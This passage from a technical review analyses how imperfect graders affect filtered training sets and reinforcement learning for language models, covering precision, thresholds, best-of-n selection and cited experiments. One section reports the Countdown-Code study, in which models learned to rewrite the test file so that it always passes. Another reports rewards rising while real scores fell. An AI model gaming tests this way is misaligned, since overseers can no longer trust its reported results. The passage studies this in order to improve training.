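The KL divergence between this distribution and the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The best of n is the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The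 formula is nearly exact when no single answer is likely. If every answer has probability at most δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is below 0.05 when n = 16 and δ is 1 in 10,000. Long worked solutions are usually unlikely enough to meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

The bound for best-of-n is 1.84 when n = 16. A threshold that accepts one sample in sixteen needs the same number of draws per kept sample but moves the distribution further, with a divergence of 2.77. The difference is larger when the divergence is averaged over the original model's samples instead of the kept ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for best-of-n in that direction, or 12.2 for n = 16. The threshold's divergence is infinite in that direction because rejected answers have probability zero.

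A threshold can also be too lenient to have much effect. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a filter on the reasoning that a recommendation model writes about a customer's history. The filter kept any reasoning with a positive score for usefulness in prediction. It rejected so few samples that it barely changed the training distribution, and results hardly improved. The log(1/Z) formula explains why, since a 95% pass rate gives a divergence of only 0.05. Most of the gain came from ranking the candidates for each history and keeping the best, though this helped less on datasets where those candidates had similar scores.

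### Precision and odds

The divergence measures how much a filter changes the model's output, and a bad filter can change it as much as a good one. To find how many kept samples are correct, write p on its own for the base accuracy. Out of all samples, a share p × TPR are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × FPR are incorrect and accepted. The pass rate is the sum of the two, so

precision = p TPR / (p TPR + (1 − p) FPR).

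Some papers use other names for the grader's rates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), for example, calls the TPR "completeness" and 1 − FPR "soundness".

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the number of correct samples for each incorrect one. Dividing the correct share of the kept set by the incorrect share gives

odds after filtering = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

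The filter multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by TPR/FPR, whatever the odds were before. A grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 multiplies them by 4.5.

| Prompts | Base accuracy | Odds before | Odds after | Precision | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 4.00 | 18.0 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.93 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.235 |

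On hard prompts, four out of five kept samples are wrong, even though the grader rejects 80% of wrong samples. To reach a precision of 0.9 on these prompts, the grader would need a TPR-to-FPR ratio of 171, for example a TPR of 0.9 with an FPR of about 0.005.

The filter raises accuracy most on medium prompts, by 36 percentage points, compared with 15 on easy prompts and 14 on hard ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the expected increase "verifier gain" and estimates it from a single pass of grading. To test the estimate, the researchers paired each of 12 models as solver with each of 12 as grader. The solver drew up to ten solutions, stopping when the grader accepted one. If the grader rejected them all, the solver returned its last attempt. The estimates predicted the measured gains, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three. This is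 expected because a solver with fewer attempts more often returns a rejected answer.

Precision depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, so halving the FPR improves it exactly as much as doubling the TPR. A grader that rejects half of all correct samples can still produce an excellent training set if it accepts very few wrong ones. However, it requires more draws per kept sample and may exclude some kinds of correct solution.

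Reinforcement learning depends on the two rates differently. Gupta and Joshi report that when the method subtracts the group's average reward, random errors scale the learning signal by TPR − FPR. On one mathematics test set, a language model grader accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so the difference was 0.50 and the ratio 2.5. In another test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a difference of 0.59 and a ratio of 30. The differences are close, but at a base accuracy of 0.3 the first grader gives a precision of 0.52 and the second 0.93. The first needs 2.1 draws per kept sample and the second 5.1. The tests used different problems, and the wrong answers in the AceMath test were synthetic, so these numbers can't be used to rank the two graders, but they show that a grader's value for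 reinforcement learning is a poor guide to its value as a filter.

The formula applies to each prompt with its own TPR and FPR. The worked table uses the same rates for every prompt, but in practice they vary with difficulty. One grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If the TPR on the table's hard prompts were 0.51 instead of 0.9, precision on those prompts would fall from 0.19 to 0.12.

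### Pooling accepted samples or giving each prompt a quota

Suppose a training run has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard prompts, and the developer draws 1,000 samples for each type. The grader accepts 760, 410 and 235 of them, of which 720, 270 and 45 are correct. If the developer keeps every accepted sample, 1,035 of the 1,405 are correct, a precision of 0.74. If the developer instead keeps the same number for each prompt, the three types have equal weight and the precision is 0.60, the average of 0.95, 0.66 and 0.19.

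The quota raises the hard prompts' share of the training set from 17% to 33%, and the grader's acceptances are least reliable on those prompts. Developers still have a reason to use quotas, because pooling fills more than half of the training set with problems that the model already solves four times out of five.

The gradient shows the same trade-off. A prompt's kept samples push the weights along ∇log Z on average, as calculated above. Pooling counts each prompt in proportion to its number of accepted samples, which is proportional to Z, so the prompt contributes Z × ∇log Z = ∇Z. The first update on the pooled set therefore raises the average pass rate over all prompts, while the first update with quotas raises the average of log Z. With quotas, going from a pass rate of 5% to 10% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. This emphasis on hard prompts is useful with a perfect grader, but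 with this one, a model could raise its pass rate on them by producing more of the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

Dropping the hard prompts and keeping quotas for the rest would give a precision of 0.80. The pass rate helps identify the hard prompts because, when the TPR is higher than the FPR, the pass rate cannot fall below the FPR and is close to it only when few samples are correct. With an FPR of 0.2, a prompt on which the grader accepts 22% of samples probably has almost no correct ones.

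### Where to put the threshold

When a grader gives scores, the developer chooses the threshold, and each threshold has its own TPR and FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves. The grader accepts everything at the top right of the curve, where both rates are 1, and almost nothing at the bottom left. The ratio TPR/FPR is the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point.

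Two graders can perform equally well at a loose threshold but very differently at a strict one. Suppose both have a TPR of 0.9 at an FPR of 0.2. The first grader's ROC curve is a straight line from the origin to that point, so a stricter threshold removes the same fraction of correct and incorrect samples. The ratio of TPR to FPR stays at 4.5, and the precision at a base accuracy of 0.3 stays at 0.66. The second grader's curve passes through a TPR of 0.5 at an FPR of 0.01. At that threshold, the ratio is 50 and the precision is 0.96, with an average of 6.4 draws per kept sample.

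As the threshold tightens, the ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that if this slope is s, the precision approaches s p / (s p + 1 − p). It can reach 1 only if the slope is infinite or if some correct samples score higher than every incorrect one. They also prove that results at loose thresholds do not determine this limit. Even if the curve bends smoothly downwards, so that a stricter threshold never lowers precision, the same results at loose thresholds are consistent with perfect precision at stricter ones or with no further improvement. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, different graders gave similar accuracy on one question at loose thresholds, then diverged as the threshold tightened.

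A fault that the grader cannot detect can limit precision however strict the threshold is. If 2% of the incorrect samples contain such a fault, so that their scores are distributed like those of correct samples, any threshold accepts the same share of them as of correct samples. The FPR is therefore at least 0.02 × TPR, and TPR/FPR cannot exceed 50. This caps precision at 0.96 for a base accuracy of 0.3 and at 0.72 for a base accuracy of 0.05. If the threshold is strict enough to reject all the other incorrect samples, every error left in the training set has the same fault.

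To choose a threshold, the developer therefore needs trusted labels for samples with very high scores. Labels spread evenly over all samples mostly measure how the grader performs at low scores.

### When the best of n gets worse

Best-of-n selection works at the same end of the ROC curve, since a larger n selects higher scores. If some wrong answers score higher than almost all correct ones, it picks them more often as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

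*V-STaR* (2024) gives a formula that makes the effect easy to measure. Grade a pool of N samples, label them as correct or incorrect, and sort them from the highest score to the lowest, numbering them from i = 0. Let αᵢ be 1 if sample i is correct and 0 if it is not, and let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from m. The accuracy of the best of k is then

Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) αᵢ / C(N, k).

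Each term counts the groups of k in which sample i has the highest score. In an example pool of six samples ranked by score, the first is wrong, the next three are correct and the last two are wrong.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best of k | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

Choosing between two samples helps because the grader ranks the correct sample above the wrong one in six of the nine possible pairs. Larger groups are more likely to include the one overrated wrong sample, which is always chosen when it is present.

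*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses the case in which the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers each follow a normal distribution. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows the effect of different thresholds, with precision calculated for a base accuracy of 0.3.

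| Threshold | TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 1.68 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.252 | 1.98 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 1.74 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.0038 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

At a threshold of 3, the filter is no better than picking samples at random, and above 3 it is worse. Similarly, best-of-n selection raises accuracy from 30% for a single sample to 39% for the best of two, but accuracy falls towards zero as n grows without limit.

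With subscripts c for correct and w for wrong, Yano and colleagues estimate the turnover at

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. In the example n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be about 3,000, so small mistakes in estimating the spread lead to very different advice. The formula finds roughly where the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one, which is not exactly the n with the best accuracy. It also leaves out the base accuracy. When wrong samples greatly outnumber correct ones, their highest score catches up sooner. Counting from a labelled pool avoids both problems, provided the pool is larger than the n in question.

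Depending on the scores, accuracy can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the accuracy curve changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of true quality. This is too general, because the curve can change direction twice if quality rises, falls and rises again as the score increases. The curve is guaranteed to change direction at most once if quality has only one peak along the range of scores.

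Using a threshold instead of best-of-n selection does not avoid the errors of a grader whose top scores are unreliable. Dorner and colleagues prove, under weak assumptions, that the two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of draws increases, and that the threshold does better for the same average number of draws. Their results are about answering questions, where the selected sample is the final output, but the same calculation applies to a training set because the samples and the selection rule are the same.

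### Extra draws on hard prompts

For a single prompt and a yes/no grader, drawing more samples does not change the expected precision, since q does not depend on the number of draws. It changes which prompts enter the training set. Suppose the developer draws N samples and keeps one accepted sample at random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses this rule, and the probability that the prompt supplies a correct sample is

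precision × (1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ).

On the hard prompts in the worked table, one draw gives a correct kept sample 4.5% of the time and a wrong one 19% of the time. With eight draws, these rise to 17% and 71%. As the number of draws, N, increases, the chance of a correct sample approaches a limit of 19%, which is the precision. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also shows that false positives lower the average success rate by at most N times the average FPR. A grader with an FPR of 0.001 therefore behaves almost like one with no false positives for ten draws, but the bound doesn't guarantee this for a thousand.

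Prompts that the model never solves are the clearest case, because every sample accepted for them is wrong. With an FPR of 0.2 and eight draws per prompt, 83% of these prompts get at least one accepted sample. Lowering the FPR to 0.02 reduces this to 15%, but drawing 64 samples per prompt raises it to 73%.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts check solutions that a grader had accepted for mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected solution. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that re-graded the solutions found less than half as many errors as the experts did in most groups. The wider experiment used direct preference optimization, but the audit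 covers only what the grader accepted, so its results also apply to filtered fine-tuning.

Their explanation is that a long wait for an acceptance is evidence of low base accuracy. If the grader accepts every correct solution and one sample in N passes, the precision formula gives (N − 1) × FPR/(1 − FPR) as the share of accepted samples that are wrong. With an FPR of 0.05, that is 5% for N = 2, 16% for N = 4 and 37% for N = 8. The audited shares start much higher and rise less steeply. No single FPR fits them, so the grader's error rates probably differed between the groups. The number of attempts is also only a rough measure of a problem's pass rate.

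A simple safeguard is to keep a prompt only when several of its samples pass. With the grader in the worked table, requiring at least four passes out of eight samples keeps 98% of easy prompts, 43% of medium ones, 9% of hard ones and 6% of those the model never solves. This assumes that the grader's errors on the eight samples are independent. If the answer key is wrong, the grader will accept the same wrong answer every time, and the rule gives no protection. The rule also discards most of the hard prompts, including some with correct solutions that the model had rarely found before.

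### The breakdown at 50% precision

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove a theorem about how bad a kept set can be before it ruins the model trained on it. Their setting is a classification problem with two labels. A generator labels each example and is wrong with probability e. A grader then keeps correctly labelled examples at rate TPR and wrongly labelled ones at rate FPR, and a new classifier trains on what remains. Define the breakdown point as

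e* = 1 / (1 + FPR/TPR).

With unlimited data, the new classifier always gives the right label if e is below e* and always gives the opposite label if e is above it.

The condition e < e* is the same as e × FPR < (1 − e) × TPR. The left side is the share of all examples that are wrong but kept, and the right side is the share that are correct and kept. The breakdown therefore comes when exactly half of the kept examples are correct. For the grader in the worked table, e* is 0.82, so the generator needs a base accuracy above 0.18. The odds formula gives the same result, since a base accuracy of 0.18 means odds of 1 to 4.5, which the filter raises to even.

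The sharp jump comes from the assumptions. With only two labels, all wrong examples in a class have the same wrong label, so they can outvote the correct ones. The theorem also assumes that examples of the same class are almost equally similar, that each survives the filter independently, and that both classes have the same error rates. The classifier is a regularised logistic regression, which cannot memorise individual exceptions in this setting. Under these conditions training works like a majority vote within each class, and unlimited data removes chance from the result. If 51% of the examples are correct, a vote among 100 examples gets the right result a little more than half the time. A vote among 10,000 gets it right about 98% of the time, and a vote among a million practically always does.

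Outside these conditions the change is gradual. Feng and colleagues trained small networks to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a task with many possible wrong answers. Their graders kept every prediction within 1% of the truth and a chosen fraction of the others. The new network's accuracy rose steadily as the grader improved. With 10 million kept examples, it overtook the generator at an e* of about 0.65. The generator's accuracy was 20.2%, so the precision formula implies that only about a third of the kept examples were within 1% of the truth at that point.

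A kept set that is mostly wrong can likewise improve a model that trains on its own samples, because any grader with a TPR above its FPR produces a kept set that is more accurate than the base model. On the hard prompts in the worked table, a model that reproduced the kept set exactly would go from 5% correct to 19%, even though 81% of its training samples were wrong. Whether precision passes 50% matters more for the model's most common answer. If all the wrong samples give the same answer, precision must pass 50% before the correct answer becomes the most common, but it can become the most common at a much lower precision if the wrong samples are spread over many answers.

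## What wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cost the trained model

A grader's error rates determine how many kept samples are wrong, but measuring how much each wrong sample harms the model requires training it. The most direct measurements come from Zhou and colleagues, who varied the grader's errors while holding the number of training samples fixed. They found that wrong acceptances reduced the model's gain roughly in proportion to their share of the kept set, while wrong rejections did not measurably reduce it. Both results depend on conditions that an ordinary training run may not meet, and other researchers have found much larger or much smaller effects.

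### A strict and a lenient check on game projects

In the video-game experiment, the model read a one-paragraph description and wrote a complete project for the Godot game engine, including its configuration, scenes and scripts. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects from ten families of games. They tested it on 25 tasks from four other families: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter. In each round, the model wrote eight projects per training task, and the grader accepted those that the engine opened and closed without a parsing, loading or resource error. The researchers then added at most two accepted projects per task to the reference projects and fine-tuned the original Qwen3-14B again on the combined set.

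Before the first round, 8.8% of the model's projects for the held-out families launched cleanly. The share rose to 13.6% after one round, 30.9% after two and 42.2% after three. Retraining with three random seeds gave similar averages of 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%.

The lenient check also opened each project in the engine but ignored parsing errors. It accepted 887 of the 888 first-round projects, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. To match the 67 projects that the strict check had supplied for the first round, the researchers took 67 of the projects the lenient check accepted, 54 of which were broken. After training on them, the model produced projects that launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, no better than before. The researchers ran this version for only one round, so the fair comparison is with the strict version's 13.6% after one round, not its 42.2% after more rounds.

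Other qualities of the training projects mattered besides precision. Replacing the 67 first-round projects with 67 from a later model, covering the same tasks, raised the clean-launch rate from 13.6% to 22.4%. Every project in both sets had passed the strict check, so the later ones must have been better in some way that the check does not measure. The check also ignores whether the game fits its description. A separate judge, not used in training, found that the share of projects that both launched and matched their descriptions rose from 5.0% to 14.4% over three rounds. Clean launches grew almost fivefold over the same period, so the share of launching projects that matched their descriptions fell from 57% to 34%.

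### The price of a wrong acceptance

Zhou and colleagues varied precision directly, using introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming problems with hidden unit tests. Their starting model, a Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on 300 solutions, solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. They built five training sets of 1,300 programs each, replacing different fractions of the correct programs with failed ones for problems already in the set. They trained on each set with 23 random seeds. The last column of the table multiplies the gain from the fully correct set by each set's precision.

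| Precision of the kept set | Gain in percentage points | Gain if proportional to precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.39 | 7.4 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.8 |

The measured gains are close to proportional to the grader's precision. The pattern also held on the 320 problems that the researchers added after they had settled the analysis using the first 150. At that rate, the earlier example grader, with its 66% precision on medium prompts, would yield about two thirds of the possible gain.

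These gains are measured against the starting model, and part of them may not come from the filter. By the zero-gradient argument, a set whose precision equals the base accuracy should bring no gain at first, because it resembles unfiltered samples. But the straight line in the table reaches zero gain only at zero precision. If that line holds at every precision, unfiltered samples that were 20% correct would add about 1.5 points, and the fully correct set's advantage over a matched control would be about 5.9 points rather than 7.4.

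The harm from wrong acceptances also depends on what the wrong samples contain. In another comparison, the researchers trained on three sets of 1,300 programs each. Programs that passed every test raised the model's score by 5.15 points, programs that passed at least half the tests but not all raised it by 2.11, and programs that failed at least one test but had valid syntax lowered it by 0.10. The second set contained no correct programs, so it would have produced no gain if the harm were strictly proportional to the share of wrong samples. It presumably helped because programs that pass most of their tests contain a good deal of correct code.

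Two of the paper's results are hard to reconcile. Both concern a rule that accepts any program passing at least half its tests, including fully correct programs. In one analysis, 58% of the accepted programs were correct, and the gain from training on them was within 0.1 points of what a proportional relationship would predict. In the other, requiring programs to pass every test improved the gain by only 0.98 points. Training on fully correct programs gained 5.15 points, so if 58% of the accepted programs were correct, the difference should have been about 2.2 points. The second accepted set may have contained a larger share of correct programs, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the proportional relationship as exact.

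### When wrong rejections are free

Zhou and colleagues next compared wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. They drew 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944 programs, each with the same number of programs for every problem. Replacing a quarter of the programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points (95% interval 0.95 to 2.23). Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct programs and filling the set from the remaining quarter changed the score by −0.03 points (interval −0.74 to +0.63). A set with half as much of each error scored 0.87 points lower, about the drop expected from its wrong acceptances alone.

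A further test separated the harm done by wrong samples from the loss of the correct ones they displaced. In a repeat on different hardware, the model trained on a set with a quarter of its programs wrong lost 2.17 points. Removing the 236 wrong programs and training on the remaining 708 reduced the loss to 0.91 points, even though this meant a quarter fewer updates. Replacing the wrong programs with copies of correct ones caused no measurable loss. Training on the wrong programs therefore did more harm than leaving them out.

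Wrong rejections did not hurt the trained model here because every problem still had enough correct programs to fill its places. A developer who draws only a few samples per prompt does not have that surplus. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time and the developer draws eight samples. If the grader accepts every correct sample, there is a 34% chance that the kept set includes a correct sample for that problem. If the grader rejects three quarters of correct samples at random, the chance falls to 10%, and the developer needs 32 draws to restore it. Random wrong rejections therefore mean that the developer must draw more samples or lose some problems from the kept set.

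Extra sampling does not help if the grader rejects every solution of a certain kind. The experiment also covered only one round of training on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the wrong programs were a mixture of the model's ordinary failures. Wrong programs could do more or less harm if they all shared one fault, or if training ran for several rounds.

### Why reinforcement learning ranks graders differently

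As already shown, the precision of a filtered set depends on the ratio TPR/FPR, while the learning signal in reinforcement learning with a group average scales with the difference TPR − FPR. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show where the difference comes from. If errors are random, a correct sample has an average reward of TPR and a wrong one an average reward of FPR. The expected reward is therefore

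FPR + (TPR − FPR) × (1 if the sample is correct, 0 if not).

Subtracting the group average removes the FPR term at the front, which is the same for every sample. The remaining difference between correct and wrong samples is TPR − FPR.

The two measures can rank graders in opposite orders. Both graders in this table are hypothetical, and the last three rows assume a base accuracy of 0.3.

| | Permissive grader | Cautious grader |
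|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| TPR/FPR | 3 | 30 |
| TPR − FPR | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Precision of the kept set | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Draws per kept sample | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| Gap in average GRPO weight | 1.20 | 0.98 |

The cautious grader makes a much better filter if the developer can afford the draws. The permissive one gives reinforcement learning a stronger signal. The last row shows the average GRPO weight of a correct sample minus that of a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive it as

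(TPR − FPR) / √(Z(1 − Z)),

where Z is the pass rate. The denominator is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when the grader accepts very few samples or nearly all of them. This helps the cautious grader on hard prompts, and at base accuracies below about 17% it has the larger gap.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

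| TPR − FPR | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Training helped when the difference was positive and ruined the model when it was slightly negative. A filter has the same break-even point, because the ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0. The paper also claims, as its title indicates, that a positive difference affects only how fast the model learns, not where it ends up. The experiment cannot confirm this, because training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind.

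At the same difference of 0.3, wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections. Zhou and colleagues saw the opposite during GRPO training with a difference of 0.75. Samples from the model trained with wrong acceptances scored 0.629 on the intact tests, slightly higher than the 0.608 for the model trained with wrong rejections. Their measurements of the training signal partly explain this. With an error-free grader, 48.8% of groups had no effect because all eight samples had the same reward. Wrong rejections reduced that share to 14.1%, and wrong acceptances to 36.7%.

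If the grader wrongly rejects one sample in a group of eight correct ones, that sample gets a weight of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. The group should have had no effect, but it now pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. A grader whose only errors are wrong acceptances can't affect such a group, because the group contains no wrong samples. Its errors do harm in groups where every sample is wrong, because a single accepted sample there gets a weight of +2.65.

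Which error does more harm should therefore depend on the base accuracy. According to the formula from Rad and colleagues, equal amounts of the two errors weaken the signal differently: wrong acceptances weaken it more when base accuracy is below 50%, and wrong rejections do when it is above. The model Rad and colleagues trained started at 12.8%. Zhou and colleagues chose problems that their model already solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and its accuracy during training passed 60%. The formula fits both results, though nobody has tested the 50% crossover by changing only the base accuracy.

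Rad and colleagues link their experimental result to a calculation about late training, in which error falls as 1/t² without wrong rejections and as 1/t with them, where t is training time. But the calculation implies that a grader that makes only wrong acceptances is better, which is the opposite of their experimental result. The calculation describes a model that is already nearly perfect, and theirs was far from that.

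### Why noise tolerance in reinforcement learning does not carry over

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that GRPO tolerated a good deal of noise. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 basic Python problems with three tests each and scored it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, there was a fixed probability that they would invert all the verdicts in its group of samples. The average score was within one point of the error-free result of 89.0 at noise rates up to 20%, and 2.0 points below it at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% noise, the score dropped sharply.

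The type of noise explains much of this tolerance. Inverting a whole group reverses its update, but at 20% noise there are four correct updates for each reversed one, so the average still points the right way. When the researchers inverted verdicts for individual samples at a rate of 10%, the best score fell by 3.6 points, compared with 0.9 for whole groups. They also left a penalty for missing code blocks uncorrupted, so the model could still learn the correct format from every group.

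A filter grades each sample once, so later verdicts can't offset its errors. If a grading fault inverts the verdicts on 20% of prompts, all the samples kept for those prompts are wrong. At a base accuracy of 50%, precision would be 80%, and a proportional loss would be a fifth of the possible gain. Qwen3-8B's score rose by about 40 points in the error-free run, so a fifth would be 8 points, far more than the loss that Plesner and colleagues measured. The tasks and methods differ too much to treat 8 points as a forecast, but a noise rate that is safe in reinforcement learning may not be safe in a filter.

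Plesner and colleagues did not settle which type of error matters more. Their experiment with unequal error rates cannot show this, because swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of training signals essentially unchanged. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter grader. Both graders accepted over 90% of correct samples, but the smaller one had lower precision, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the trained model's real score fell. Each grader had only one run and graded a different model's output, so the gap cannot be attributed to precision alone.

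### One per cent of cheating samples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a case where the wrong 1% of a set with 99% precision mattered a great deal later. If the harm were proportional to the errors, such a set would be almost as good as a perfect one. The task is to combine some numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test that checks its answer, so it can pass either by solving the problem or by rewriting the test so that it always succeeds.

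The researchers fine-tuned the models on samples from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than on the models' own output. A filter kept the 15,599 samples that passed the test, and about 190 of these (1.2%) had cheated. Immediately after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, using the same exploitable test as the reward. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80 to 90% of their solutions at the peak. Neither had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

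The size of the effect varied between models, and Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat at all. In a second experiment with three smaller models, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 samples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. All three models began cheating earlier when the share of cheats was larger. This suggests that the cheating samples, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the behaviour.

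A developer who tested these models after the filtered stage would have found nothing wrong, because the damage required a later stage that rewarded the same fault. The experiment therefore shows that a score taken after one round can miss the harm from a rare fault if the grader will be used again. It does not show that a 1% error rate would harm a single round of filtered fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues measured only the score after one round, and their wrong samples gave the model no shortcut to learn.

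### Correct programs that fail a bad test

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) found that an acceptance rule can be too strict. The study used training data in which language models wrote both the programs and the unit tests. Accepting programs that passed most of the tests instead of all, or using a language model's judgement, raised pass@1 by 2 to 4 points. Relaxing the threshold helped only when the tests were varied and complex enough.

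This is compatible with the finding that wrong rejections do no harm, because faulty tests cause a different kind of rejection. Suppose a problem has 20 tests, and each has a 3% chance of expecting the wrong output. All 20 are right for only 54% of problems. On the other 46%, the all-tests rule rejects every correct program, so the training set loses the problem or, worse, keeps only programs that reproduce the faulty output. Zhou and colleagues' experiment excluded such losses by fixing the number of programs per problem.

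Allowing one failed test keeps correct programs eligible on 88% of the problems. A wrong program still has to pass 19 of 20 tests, which is difficult if the tests are varied, but only two if there are three tests. That would explain why leniency helped only with richer tests. The figures here are illustrative, not measurements from the paper.

### Useful steps in rejected samples

Long samples can be partly right. A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug, and a filter based only on the final tests discards all of them if the fix fails. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the useful steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on records of a stronger model's attempts, so their results also concern learning from a teacher, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

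| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful attempts and 5,000 failed ones with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

Training on the failed attempts alone produced 90% of the gain from training on the successful ones. If the value of training data were proportional to its share of successful attempts, the failed attempts would have had no value. Most steps in a failed attempt are sound, and the student also had much to learn from a teacher that was better at the task. A model that trains on its own failures has no better teacher to learn from, so this result is little evidence of how useful those failures are for self-training.

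Masking keeps harmful steps in the text that the model reads but omits them from the loss, so the model trains on the recovery but not on the mistake. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the steps at a cost of $660. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. The model trained on the masked data still scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained on the successful attempts alone, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.3. The benefit is uncertain because this gain is close to the average difference of 1.1 points between two training runs with different seeds, and because masking steps in the successful attempts as well reduced the score to 29.4%.

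Other developers mask only the steps that produce an error message, which requires no judgement by a model. *SWE-Lego* (2026) attributes a gain of more than two points to this method, again when training on an expert's attempts. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a model's own samples. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-72B ten times on each task, kept 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and masked the steps with formatting errors. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 11% to about 20%. Badly formatted commands had caused many of the model's initial problems, and the result does not separate the effect of masking from the effect of keeping only attempts that passed.

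### Stricter grading, more samples or a looser rule

The choice between these options depends on how many samples each requires. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 kept samples on prompts with a base accuracy of 0.3 and can set the grader to any of three thresholds.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision | Samples drawn | Samples discarded | Correct samples discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1,553 | 553 | 9 |
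| Middle | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 2,439 | 1,439 | 73 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 6,369 | 5,369 | 955 |

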